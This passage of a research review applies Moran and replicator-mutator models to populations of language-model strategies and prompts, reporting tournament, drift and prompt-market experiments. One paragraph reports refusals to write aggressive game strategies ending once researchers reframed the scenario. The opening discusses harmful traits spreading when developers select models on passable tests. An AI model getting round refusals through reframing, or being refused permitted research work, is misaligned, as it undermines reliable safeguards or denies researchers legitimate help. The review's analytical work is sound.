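The simulation contains no language models, and its starting mix of beliefs is an assumption. Beliefs act independently, and harming users never reduces a model's number of descendants, whereas a real developer might withdraw a harmful model. Eicher represented better evaluators by raising the correlation between signal and value, so their benefit is partly built in. The work supports the claim that if developers select on a test that models with some harmful traits can pass, those traits can spread, much as a market that prices one trait can change another. How far this applies to real models depends on how well test scores predict behavior in use, especially for high-scoring models, and the simulation cannot measure this.

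### Measuring who copies, and why

To predict whether a strategy will spread, a researcher first has to know who does the copying. It may be a user, a developer, a program that replaces weak agents, or the agents themselves. Agents that see each other's results do not necessarily imitate the best ones. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compares language models with people and with simple statistical programs in a search for good locations on a grid. The language models copied others 77% of the time and people 54%. Statistical programs that copied more also earned much more, but the link between copying and earnings was weakest for the language models. Even when agents copy often, the selection intensity β is close to zero if they copy without regard to payoff, and any strategy that is common or visible can then spread.

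*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its agents chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and a simple program did better when it could observe a peer's last choice and reward. Agents built on three small language models did not, and those using GPT-OSS-20B earned about half as much reward per unit of text processed as agents working alone. Larger models may well use such information better, but researchers need to test whether they imitate successful peers before assuming that they do.

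Second, a researcher needs to establish what evidence the copier acts on, because behaviour alone can mislead. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* analyses human experiments in which players' moves matched the previous move of their most successful neighbour about 75% of the time. Defection was almost always the most successful move, so players who defected for any reason seemed to be copying. To avoid this mistake, a researcher can vary the payoffs separately from the strategies and check whether copying follows the payoffs.

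Copiers may also overestimate what they can learn from another player's payoff. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) shows that when players differ in their circumstances, copying a higher earner can lower the copier's payoff. A small firm that adopts a large firm's expensive assistant may lose money on it. The assistant still gains a user, so it spreads for a while because of earnings that its new users don't get.

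Finally, β is the strength of the response. The payoff-scaling study used 0.1, while Willis and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues used 1. None of them estimated β from real users, though this is possible. Under the Fermi rule, the natural logarithm of the odds of copying equals β times the payoff gap. If 62% of users switch to an assistant that earned 0.5 more than theirs, the odds are 62 to 38, their natural logarithm is 0.49, and β is 0.49/0.5, or about 1.

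One observation isn't enough, however, because the rule also implies that half of all users switch when the payoffs are equal. People who have to move their files and learn a new product probably switch much less often. Suppose that 8% of them switch to an assistant that earned 0.5 more and 3% to one that earned 0.5 less. The net movement is then 5 percentage points per comparison, whereas the Fermi rule with β at 1 gives 24.5, so a forecast using that rule would overestimate how fast the better assistant spreads by a factor of about five.

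## Chance and selection in small populations of language-model strategies

Even if agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, the better strategy doesn't always win. In a population of a dozen agents, the highest earner may drop out before anyone copies it, and a poor earner may happen to leave several copies in a row. The replicator equation leaves out this kind of luck. Experiments with strategies written by language models have often used populations of only one or two dozen, so interpreting their results requires knowing what chance alone would have produced.

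### The Moran process

The standard model of a small population is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran published in 1958. At each step, one member, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, makes a copy of itself. The copy replaces a member picked at random, so the population stays the same size. No new types enter, so one type eventually takes over completely, which is called fixation.

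Suppose 11 agents have a fitness of 1 and a newcomer has a fitness of 2. The newcomer has a 2 in 13 chance of being copied next and a 1 in 12 chance of being replaced. Even if its descendants stay twice as fit as the other agents, they take over the population only about half the time and otherwise die out.

If all 12 agents have the same fitness, each is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. The probability of taking over is then 1/12, or 8.3%, for a single newcomer and 4/12 for a type that starts with four members. In a population of N, the neutral benchmark for one newcomer is 1/N. Selection favours a newcomer only if it takes over more often than that.

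When fitness depends on who else is present, the calculation needs one more step. Let f(i) be the fitness of the newcomer's type when it has i members, and g(i) the fitness of the other type at that point. A step that loses the newcomer's type a member is g(i)/f(i) times as likely as a step that gains it one. Write φ(i) for its chance of taking over from i members. As *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* shows, each further member then adds to this chance in a fixed ratio to what the last one added:

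φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = [g(i)/f(i)] × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)].

The chance is 0 with no members and 1 with N members, so all the additions must sum to 1. This gives the chance that a single newcomer takes over, in the form used by *Evolutionary Games with Affine Fitness Functions* (2011):

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ Π g(i)/f(i)),

where the product Π runs from i = 1 to k and the sum Σ runs from k = 1 to N − 1. If both types always have the same fitness, every product is 1 and the formula gives 1/N.

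Chance matters less in larger populations. According to *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, if the population grows without limit while the strength of selection stays the same, the dynamics lose their randomness and follow a replicator equation. Hawks and doves, which coexist forever under the replicator equation, eventually reach fixation under the Moran process, meaning that one strategy replaces the other, but the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size.

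### From a prompt to a population

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used the Moran process to test whether competition favours aggressive or cooperative strategies written by language models. They asked each model to write a complete strategy in advance because earlier research had found that models choose single moves badly, and because people can inspect a written strategy before using it.

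1. The researchers ask a model for a strategy with a given attitude: aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The Default prompt describes the game directly. The Refine prompt also has the model criticise and rewrite its first answer. The Prose prompt disguises the game as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols.

2. The model writes the strategy in ordinary language. For each model and prompt, the researchers collect 25 strategies per attitude.

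3. A language model turns each strategy into a Python program. The researchers check the programs for safety, then repair or replace any that don't work.

4. The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1) for 1,000 rounds per match. In some tournaments, each player's move has a 10% chance of turning into the opposite move, which represents mistakes in carrying out a decision.

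5. A Moran process runs on 12 agents, each of which has an attitude instead of a fixed strategy. For every match, an agent draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random. Its fitness is its total payoff against the other 11 agents. The process ends when all 12 have the same attitude.

Agents therefore inherit an attitude rather than a specific program. Selection never picks out the best of the 25 aggressive programs, and the models write no new programs once selection begins. Willis and colleagues chose this design to measure what a request for an aggressive strategy typically produces.

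The researchers ran each condition 100 times with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the population started with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, and none made mistakes, aggressive agents took over in 4% to 19% of runs, compared with the 33% expected from chance. Most cooperative and neutral programs opened by cooperating and then roughly copied the opponent's last move. Aggressive programs usually opened by defecting, so they provoked retaliation and missed the benefits of cooperation.

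The Prose prompt originally included a scenario about academic researchers who could share or hide their findings, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

### Repeating the experiment with four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) repeated the procedure with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. He kept the 25 strategies per attitude and the 12 agents but ran each condition 500 times. Half the conditions began with four agents of each attitude, and the other half with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive agents took over.

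| Model and prompt | Balanced start | Balanced start, 10% errors | Mostly aggressive start | Mostly aggressive start, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Prose | 5 | 28 | 32 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Refine | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Default | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 24 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Refine | 21 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
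| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Default | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Prose | 19 | 36 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Refine | 27 | 32 | 62 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Default | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Prose | 12 | 31 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Refine | 4 | 25 | 28 | 60 |
| Chance alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without errors, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of the balanced runs. They did worse than chance in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, which agrees with the original study. When they started as the majority, they took over in 12% to 65% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance, although 65% is too close to 67% to count as a disadvantage.

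Errors helped the aggressive agents in every combination. With errors, aggressive agents took over in 14% to 40% of the balanced runs, and the share was above a third in three of the 12 combinations. When they started as the majority, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Three combinations exceeded the 67% benchmark (two, according to the paper's text), but only the 73% and 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded it by more than chance could easily produce in 500 runs.

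The prompt mattered about as much as the company behind the model, though Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company is the best predictor of the outcome. With Claude, changing only the prompt raised the rate of aggressive takeovers in the balanced, error-free runs from 2% to 23%, while the four models differed by up to 12 percentage points under the Default prompt. Google's two models also differed, at 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

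### Why errors help aggressive agents

Errors narrow the payoff gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If two agents always try to cooperate but 10% of their moves go wrong, each earns an average of 2.89 per round instead of 3. If both always try to defect, each earns 1.29 instead of 1, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake.

Retaliation can greatly increase what cooperative agents lose to errors. In the 2025 study, cooperative strategies that Claude wrote under the Default prompt earned 2.99 per round against each other without errors and 2.07 with them. The errors alone would have lowered the score by about a tenth of a point, so most of the loss came from how the strategies reacted to them. Willis and colleagues also suggest that errors make aggression harder to recognize, because an agent can no longer be sure that an opponent who defects meant to do so.

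As payoffs become more alike, chance has more influence on which strategy takes over. With the Refine prompt and errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neutral agents earned 0.06 to 0.13 points more per round than its aggressive agents against every attitude. Yet aggressive agents took over in 37 of 100 balanced runs, and neutral agents in 29. The difference in payoffs was too small to show reliably in so few runs.

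### A worked example

In the 2026 replication, the Gemini 2.5 Flash strategies from the Prose prompt have payoffs that show the effect of population size well. Without errors, the average payoffs per round were:

| Own attitude | Against cooperative | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 2.574 | 0.985 |
| Aggressive | 1.796 | 1.290 |

Each attitude earns a higher average payoff against itself than the other attitude earns against it, so by these averages both are evolutionarily stable. The remaining figures in this example are calculated from these payoffs, leaving out the neutral agents, and are not reported in the paper.

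Let x be the share of cooperative agents in a very large population. A cooperative agent earns 0.985 + 1.589x on average, and an aggressive one earns 1.290 + 0.506x. These payoffs are equal when x = 0.305/1.083, or about 28%. Cooperative agents spread above that share and decline below it, so a few cooperative agents could never take over.

With 12 agents, the threshold is higher because no agent plays against itself. Each of four cooperative agents has only three others to cooperate with, and the four still earn slightly less than the eight aggressive agents. Cooperative agents earn more only when there are at least five of them, or 42% of the population. Even when they start with fewer, their number can reach five by chance.

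| Cooperative agents out of 12 | Their average payoff | Aggressive agents' average payoff | Chance that cooperative agents take over | Chance if payoffs were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 1.336 | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 1.418 | 1.474 | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.563 | 1.520 | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| 8 | 1.996 | 1.658 | 78.4% | 66.7% |
| 11 | 2.430 | 1.796 | 96.6% | 91.7% |

The first figure in the fourth column comes from setting f(i) and g(i) equal to the average payoffs. The ratio g(i)/f(i) falls from 1.336/0.985 = 1.356 at i = 1 to 0.739 at i = 11. The 11 products in the formula add up to 15.48, so a lone cooperative agent takes over with a probability of 1/(1 + 15.48), or 6.1%.

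The chance for a lone aggressive agent among 11 cooperative ones is the same figure multiplied by the product of all 11 ratios, 0.562, which gives 3.4%. Both chances are below the neutral 8.3%, so selection opposes whichever attitude is rare, and it opposes the aggressive newcomer more strongly.

These two chances also determine the population's long-run behavior if agents occasionally switch attitude at random, equally often in each direction. When these mutations are rare, one attitude nearly always takes over before the next mutation occurs. The population then spends 6.1/(6.1 + 3.4), or about 64%, of its time all cooperative and the rest all aggressive. Some researchers rank agents by these long-run shares.

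The 64% depends heavily on the population size. With the same payoffs and 100 agents, a lone cooperative agent takes over an aggressive population less than 0.1% of the time. A lone aggressive agent is tens of thousands of times less likely to take over a cooperative one, so in the long run the population would be cooperative more than 99.9% of the time. But a population that started aggressive could stay that way for a very long time.

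The result also depends on setting fitness equal to payoff. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters here, so multiplying every payoff by the same number has no effect, but adding the same amount to each changes the result. The opposite is true under the Fermi rule. If every agent also earned 10 per round from work unrelated to the game, the chance of taking over the population would be 8.2% for a lone cooperative agent and 7.2% for a lone aggressive one, and the cooperative share of time would fall from 64% to 53%. If a company's agents earned most of their income outside such games, the outcome would be closer to chance.

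### How much does the simulation add?

The language models affect the result only through the tournament's table of average payoffs. The formula can approximate the rest of the calculation without simulation. Counting neutral agents as cooperative gives the following percentages for aggressive takeovers without errors.

| Strategies | Balanced start: formula | Balanced start: 500 runs | Mostly aggressive start: formula | Mostly aggressive start: 500 runs |
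|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Default | 2% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prose | 22% | 24% | 64% | 65% |

The close match for Claude makes sense because its cooperative and neutral agents earned almost the same payoffs. The match for Gemini is partly luck, because its cooperative agents earned 2.574 against each other but only 2.086 against neutral agents.

Claude's cooperative agents earned 1.890 against aggressive ones, which earned only 1.000 against each other. By the same formula, a lone cooperative agent takes over a group of 12 about 41% of the time, and a lone aggressive agent 0.2% of the time. Cooperative agents have an advantage even when they are rare, unlike those using Gemini's Prose strategies, which must first become common.

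Running the Moran process more times makes its result more precise, but it doesn't show whether the same model would write similar strategies if asked again. The 500 runs in each condition all use one set of 75 strategies, 25 for each attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar rightly limits his conclusions to the strategies he collected. To measure how much strategies vary from one set to another, a researcher would have to generate several sets and build a payoff table for each.

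### Cooperative and neutral agents are often the same

In the replication, cooperative agents won more runs than either rival attitude in ten of the 12 balanced conditions without errors. How strongly this supports cooperation depends on how the runs divide between cooperative and neutral agents. For Claude with the Default prompt, cooperative and neutral agents each won 49% of runs, and the paper counts the case as neutral because neutral agents won four more runs out of 500.

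If two attitudes produce the same behaviour, which one survives depends on chance. In only three of the 12 conditions was the difference between cooperative and neutral takeover rates more than twice its standard error, a rough test of whether the difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearest for GPT-5.4 Mini with the Refine prompt, where cooperative agents won 70% of runs and neutral agents won 26%. In most of the other conditions, aggressive agents lost, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that cooperative agents beat neutral ones.

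Willis and colleagues noticed the same similarity in 2025. They suggest that the models either can't tell the two attitudes apart in this game or tend to cooperate even when asked to be neutral. Under the second explanation, the models would have a real bias towards cooperation in what they write, which selection did not produce.

The similarity also makes the "balanced" start uneven, because four cooperative and four neutral agents behave much like eight cooperative agents facing four aggressive ones. If the population instead starts with six cooperative and six aggressive agents, the formula predicts aggressive takeovers in 41% of runs for Gemini's Prose strategies, compared with 22% from the original start. Aggression is still at a disadvantage, since 41% is below the new benchmark of 50%, but readers shown only one of the two figures would get very different impressions depending on which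 they saw.

Researchers could change the benchmark just as easily by adding attitudes. If they asked for "ruthless" strategies as well as aggressive and cooperative ones, with four agents of each, two thirds of the agents would start out hostile. No starting mix is correct in general. To predict the outcome in a real market, researchers would need to know how often people ask their agents to be aggressive.

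The labels also don't show how well a population does after one attitude has taken over. Refinement made aggressive takeovers more common with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but much less harmful. When all agents are aggressive, they earn 1.00 per round with Claude's Default strategies but 2.43 with its Refine strategies, because the refined versions cooperate much more. The second figure is close to the 2.57 that Gemini's cooperative Prose agents earn with each other.

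### Do Chinese models behave differently?

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) applied the procedure to DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. In the May replication, a model from each company had coded that company's strategies, so a difference between companies could have come from the models' programming rather than the strategies. This time GPT-5.4 Mini wrote all the code. Willis and colleagues had also used a single model, ChatGPT-4o, to code every strategy in the original experiment, although *Not a Monolith* says that experiment had the same weakness as the replication.

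Aggressive agents again did worse than chance in balanced populations without errors, taking over in 1% to 23% of runs. With errors, they took over in 25% to 44% of runs, and the rate was above a third for seven of the 12 combinations. When they started as the majority, they took over in 17% to 70% of runs without errors and 55% to 80% with them.

Under the Default prompt in balanced, error-free populations, the four Chinese models averaged 5% aggressive takeovers, the same as the four models in the May study. The Chinese models differed more from one another, ranging from 1% for Qwen to 9% for DeepSeek. This supports the paper's main conclusion that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how its strategies will fare.

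Errors changed the result most for Qwen, whose aggressive agents took over in 1% of balanced runs without errors and 44% of those with errors. The models wrote separate strategies for games with errors, so this difference may reflect the new strategies as well as the errors themselves. It shows that tests without errors can reveal little about how agents perform when errors occur.

Cooperative agents were the most frequent winners in six of the 12 balanced conditions without errors, compared with nine in the first version of the May study. The earlier count later became ten, because two of the Gemini 3.1 Pro strategy sets had been incomplete, with 21 and seven strategies instead of 75. These counts are fragile. When Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode eight of the 75 strategies in each set and ran the process again, the number of cooperative wins rose from six to nine, although no individual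 percentage moved by more than 5.6 points. Wherever the winner changed, it switched between cooperative and neutral. The figures for aggressive agents under the Default prompt moved by at most four points, so the finding that aggression did badly is much more robust than the finding that cooperation won.

### Aggression can win a shorter game

All these experiments used matches of 1,000 rounds, which strongly favours agents that cooperate but retaliate. A Tit-for-Tat agent playing against one that always defects loses the first round and then defects too, so it earns 999 points and the defector earns 1,004. Two Tit-for-Tat agents earn 3,000 points each, so the gain from meeting a cooperative partner far outweighs the loss from being exploited once.

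If a match can end after any round, then with the same payoffs, defectors can invade a Tit-for-Tat population when the probability of ending is above one half, but not when it is below. At 75%, an average match lasts 1.3 rounds. A defector then earns about 5.3 points against a Tit-for-Tat agent, while two Tit-for-Tat agents earn 4 each.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the probability that a match would end. Their language models were told this probability and chose every move during the match instead of writing a program in advance. In the main experiments, the population of 24 consisted of two agents running an OpenAI model, two running a Gemini model, and two copies each of ten traditional strategies, such as Tit-for-Tat. It went through five phases of matches.

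| Newer models | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini agents in last phase | OpenAI agents in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long matches | 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| Medium matches | 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Very short matches | 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

In the very short matches, Gemini defected almost every time and OpenAI's model almost never did. By the last phase, the only other survivors were eight copies of a strategy that opens by defecting. A game that nearly always ends at once rewards defection, so this result is consistent with the finding that cooperative strategies do well in 1,000-round matches.

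Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapts to its circumstances and that OpenAI's model is too trusting. The cooperation rates support this for the models and prompts they tested. The population figures are weaker evidence because they ran each condition only once. A difference of one agent, like the one in the long matches, could easily disappear in a second run.

They also used a different selection rule from the Moran process. After each phase, they divided each kind's score by the average score, squared that ratio, multiplied it by the number of agents of that kind, and rounded to a whole number. Squaring exaggerates large differences in score, but small ones disappear in the rounding. A kind with two agents had to score about 12% above average to gain a third, or about 13% below average to lose one.

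This explains why the population in the medium matches with the newer models didn't change in five phases. The same result would follow whenever all 12 kinds scored within about 12% of the average, though Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a 25% chance of ending as a "sweet spot" for stability. Under a Moran process, small differences in score would have shifted each kind's odds of spreading, and chance alone would eventually have eliminated all but one kind.

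## Mutation when changes are written, biased or chosen

In the Moran process, as in the replicator equation, a copy is identical to its original. But people who copy a system prompt often have a language model adapt it first. The adaptation is a mutation in the broad sense of any change made when someone copies or revises an inherited unit. Biologists usually treat mutations as rare accidents, unconnected to what the organism needs. A language model can change every prompt it copies, and it tends to make the same kinds of change each time. If it has seen the previous results, it can also aim for what would have earned more.

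### The replicator-mutator equation

Write Q for the replicator-mutator equation's table of copying errors, in which the entry q(j,i) is the probability that a copy of type j turns out to be type i. Leaving aside a second kind of mutation for the moment, the equation that Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, analyse is

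dx(i)/dt = Σ x(j) f(j) q(j,i) − x(i) f̄,

where the sum runs over every type j, including i itself. Type j produces copies at the rate x(j)f(j), and a fraction q(j,i) of them arrive as type i. The last term shrinks all types at the same rate, so that the shares still add up to one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperators die out under the replicator equation. If one copy in 100 switches to the other strategy, cooperators settle at about 1% of the population. If one in ten switches, they settle at about 13%. Cooperators still earn less than defectors, but they persist because some copies of defectors switch to cooperation by mistake.

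In the second kind of mutation, members change type at a fixed rate μ, whether or not they copy anyone. This adds −μ(nx(i) − 1) to the equation for x(i), the share of type i among n types, and pulls every share towards 1/n, much as exploration does for a Q-learner. Balabanova and colleagues prove that when both kinds of mutation are present, a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that grows and is then split equally, settles at a single mix with fewer than half cooperating.

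The equation assumes fixed mutation probabilities that don't depend on payoffs or on how common each type is. Many studies add further assumptions, such as the one in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) that a mutant is equally likely to become any of the other types. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) separates the overall mutation rate from the relative probabilities of the different changes. This is more useful here because a language model can have a high mutation rate, a strong bias toward certain changes, or both.

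Weak mutation is mostly benign. Bauer (2020), in *Mutation in Evolutionary Game Dynamics and Learning*, proves that it stabilises Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. In Matching Pennies, the strategy mix spirals inward instead of looping endlessly around the equilibrium. At a mutation rate μ of 0.01, each loop near the equilibrium is about 22% smaller than the one before. But a model that rewrites every prompt it copies has the highest possible mutation rate, measured by changes to the text, so the rate that matters is how often a rewrite changes the trait under study.

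### A trend without selection

Suppose a researcher sorts prompts into terse and elaborate ones. A language model rewrites every prompt once per generation, turning terse prompts into elaborate ones 20% of the time and elaborate prompts into terse ones 5% of the time. Both types leave the same number of copies, so there is no selection. If x is the elaborate share, the next generation's share is

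0.95x + 0.2(1 − x).

The elaborate share, x, stops changing when 0.2(1 − x) = 0.05x, so the population settles at 80% elaborate. Starting from 10%, the elaborate share reaches 28% after one generation, 63% after five and 76% after ten. A chart of those ten generations would look like a fitter type taking over. In the Price equation, all of this change belongs to the transmission term.

A trend alone therefore doesn't prove selection, and the more common type may not be the fitter one. If terse prompts left 20% more copies than elaborate ones, elaborate prompts would still make up 68% of the population under the replicator-mutator equation. Terse prompts would have to leave 50% more copies to make up half of it.

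### How models drift when nobody selects

The 20% and 5% are invented, but researchers have measured similar biases. In Perez, Kovač and colleagues' *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), language models passed a text along a chain of 50 steps. At each step, a new instance received the previous text with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers started from 20 human-written texts and tracked changes in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

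To find out where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If the slope s is close to zero, chains end up in nearly the same place wherever they start, so the attractor is strong. Its position is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept. For the invented prompts, the line after ten generations would be 0.755 + 0.056 × initial share, which would put the attractor at 0.755/0.944, or 80%. The method can therefore locate an attractor even when the mutation probabilities are unknown.

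Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than constrained ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are old, so the attractors' exact positions are weak evidence about current models. But an instruction to write a variation on a prompt is fairly open-ended, so experimenters should expect it to pull the text toward some attractor.

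Mutation can also stop producing new variants. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid. The model made 300 changes in a row, and they accepted every valid one, good or bad. They repeated this with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, then counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether it turns left or right.

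In 87% of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143. Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs indefinitely.

The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Chains averaged 140 skeletons with the wording "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 with "a small mutation". In a smaller test of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4's most repetitive chain had a single skeleton, while the most varied chain from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on had 225. Each pairing of model and prompt had only one chain, so the ranking of models is tentative. Programs with the same skeleton can also behave differently, so a chain with one skeleton isn't necessarily without variation. Still, a mutation table measured for one instruction may be useless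 for another that sounds almost the same.

Biased mutation limits what selection can achieve. Uniform mutation eventually tries every strategy on the list, but a model that keeps reusing a few templates may never write the strategy that would have won. A population can then look stable only because the model hasn't proposed a strategy that could displace the current ones.

### Cooperation that evolved without a control

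*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an influential result that is hard to interpret for this reason. Twelve agents played a Donor Game. Each began with 10 units, and in each of 12 rounds half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. No pair met twice, so giving could benefit a donor only through reputation. Donors saw how the recipient and its earlier partners had behaved in up to three previous rounds.

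After each generation, the six richest agents stayed and six new agents replaced the others. The new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify the strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

Average wealth, which measures cooperation here, rose clearly in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell in all five runs with GPT-4o, though only slightly in absolute terms, and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the three Claude runs where wealth rose, first-generation agents donated between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses below some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are limited evidence for one.

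They offer three explanations for the difference between models. Claude may have started out more generous, or its strategies may have been better at withholding donations from free riders, so that generous agents survived. The third explanation is mutation bias. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Such a bias would produce a difference between the models even if survival were random.

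Selection probably played some part, because the more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two for GPT-4o. A control that discarded six random agents each generation would have measured selection's effect. Vallinder and Hughes didn't run one, but they suggested comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

Every agent also knew from its instructions that the best-performing half would survive, and every new agent's instructions showed which advice had scored well. The new agents could therefore have worked out what to change, and change made that way would be neither blind mutation nor selection.

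### Two markets and a neutral control

Pilgrim and colleagues cite this missing control as a reason for the design of their October 2026 market simulation. Its 20 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrote their first prompts by varying one short ancestor prompt. In each of 25 rounds, all agents answered the same arithmetic problem, made of two products of five-digit numbers.

Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of one) they wrote. To replace a bankrupt agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation".

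Neither the agents nor the rewriting model knew the payment rules or received any feedback, so the agents could not adapt to their market and the rewriting model could not aim for changes that would earn more.

The first agents were far from meeting the requirements of either market. In the accuracy market, an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the first agents were right 37% of the time. In the token market, the limit was 100 tokens per answer, and the first agents used about 300.

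The neutral control had no payments. Two random agents dropped out each round, and rewritten copies of random agents' prompts replaced them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, generating 1,751 prompts in total.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Final agents from the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
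| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The control's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the paper's 12 tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 before correction), but ten runs are too few to rule out a bias of this size, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that there may be one. An upward bias would make sense, because a model asked to vary a one-line prompt will often add to it, and added instructions to be careful lead to longer and better working.

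Comparing each market with the control changes how much of its result can be attributed to selection. Accuracy in the accuracy market rose by 57 points from the first round but ended only 27 points above the control, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.041). In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the control, so a comparison with the first round alone would understate the effect of selection. The increase in tokens in the accuracy market can't be attributed to selection, because 443 tokens is not significantly above the control's 383.

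The control is not a perfect match for the accuracy market. Going by the paper's counts of agents, about 19 were replaced per run in the accuracy market and 48 in the control. Mutation bias had more chances to act in the control, so selection may have contributed more than 27 points to the rise. Turnover in the token market was almost the same as in the control.

The lineages are more direct evidence of selection. In the control, chance alone reduced the 20 founding lineages to about seven. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

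The inherited unit is a prompt in plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" and "Double-check your calculations". Those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Evolution was incomplete after 25 rounds, when the average agent in the token market was using 160 tokens per answer and losing 60 units a round.

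### Paying for one trait and moving another

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nobody rewarded wrong answers or penalised right ones. Breeders know this problem well, because selecting for one trait also changes any other trait that animals tend to inherit with it.

The standard formula for this, which Russell Lande published in 1979, is

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradients, β, measure how strongly each trait affects fitness when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of heritable variances and covariances, which show how much each trait varies and which traits vary together. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) separates selection, which changes who survives within a generation, from the evolutionary response, which depends on what the next generation inherits.

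With accuracy (A) and token use (T) as the two traits, the formula for accuracy is

ΔA = G(A,A) β(A) + G(A,T) β(T).

The first term is the direct response, and the second is the indirect response. In the token market, β(A) was zero, because accuracy had no effect on an agent's balance if token use stayed the same. But β(T) was negative, and agents that wrote more were also more accurate, so G(A,T) was presumably positive. The second term was therefore negative, and accuracy fell.

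Across all the agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82. It was almost the same in the accuracy market (0.82), the token market (0.81) and the control (0.78), so it comes from the model rather than from selection. A language model does long multiplication much better when it writes out the steps. Claude's separate thinking mode was off and the agents had no calculator, so agents whose prompts told them not to write out the steps had to guess.

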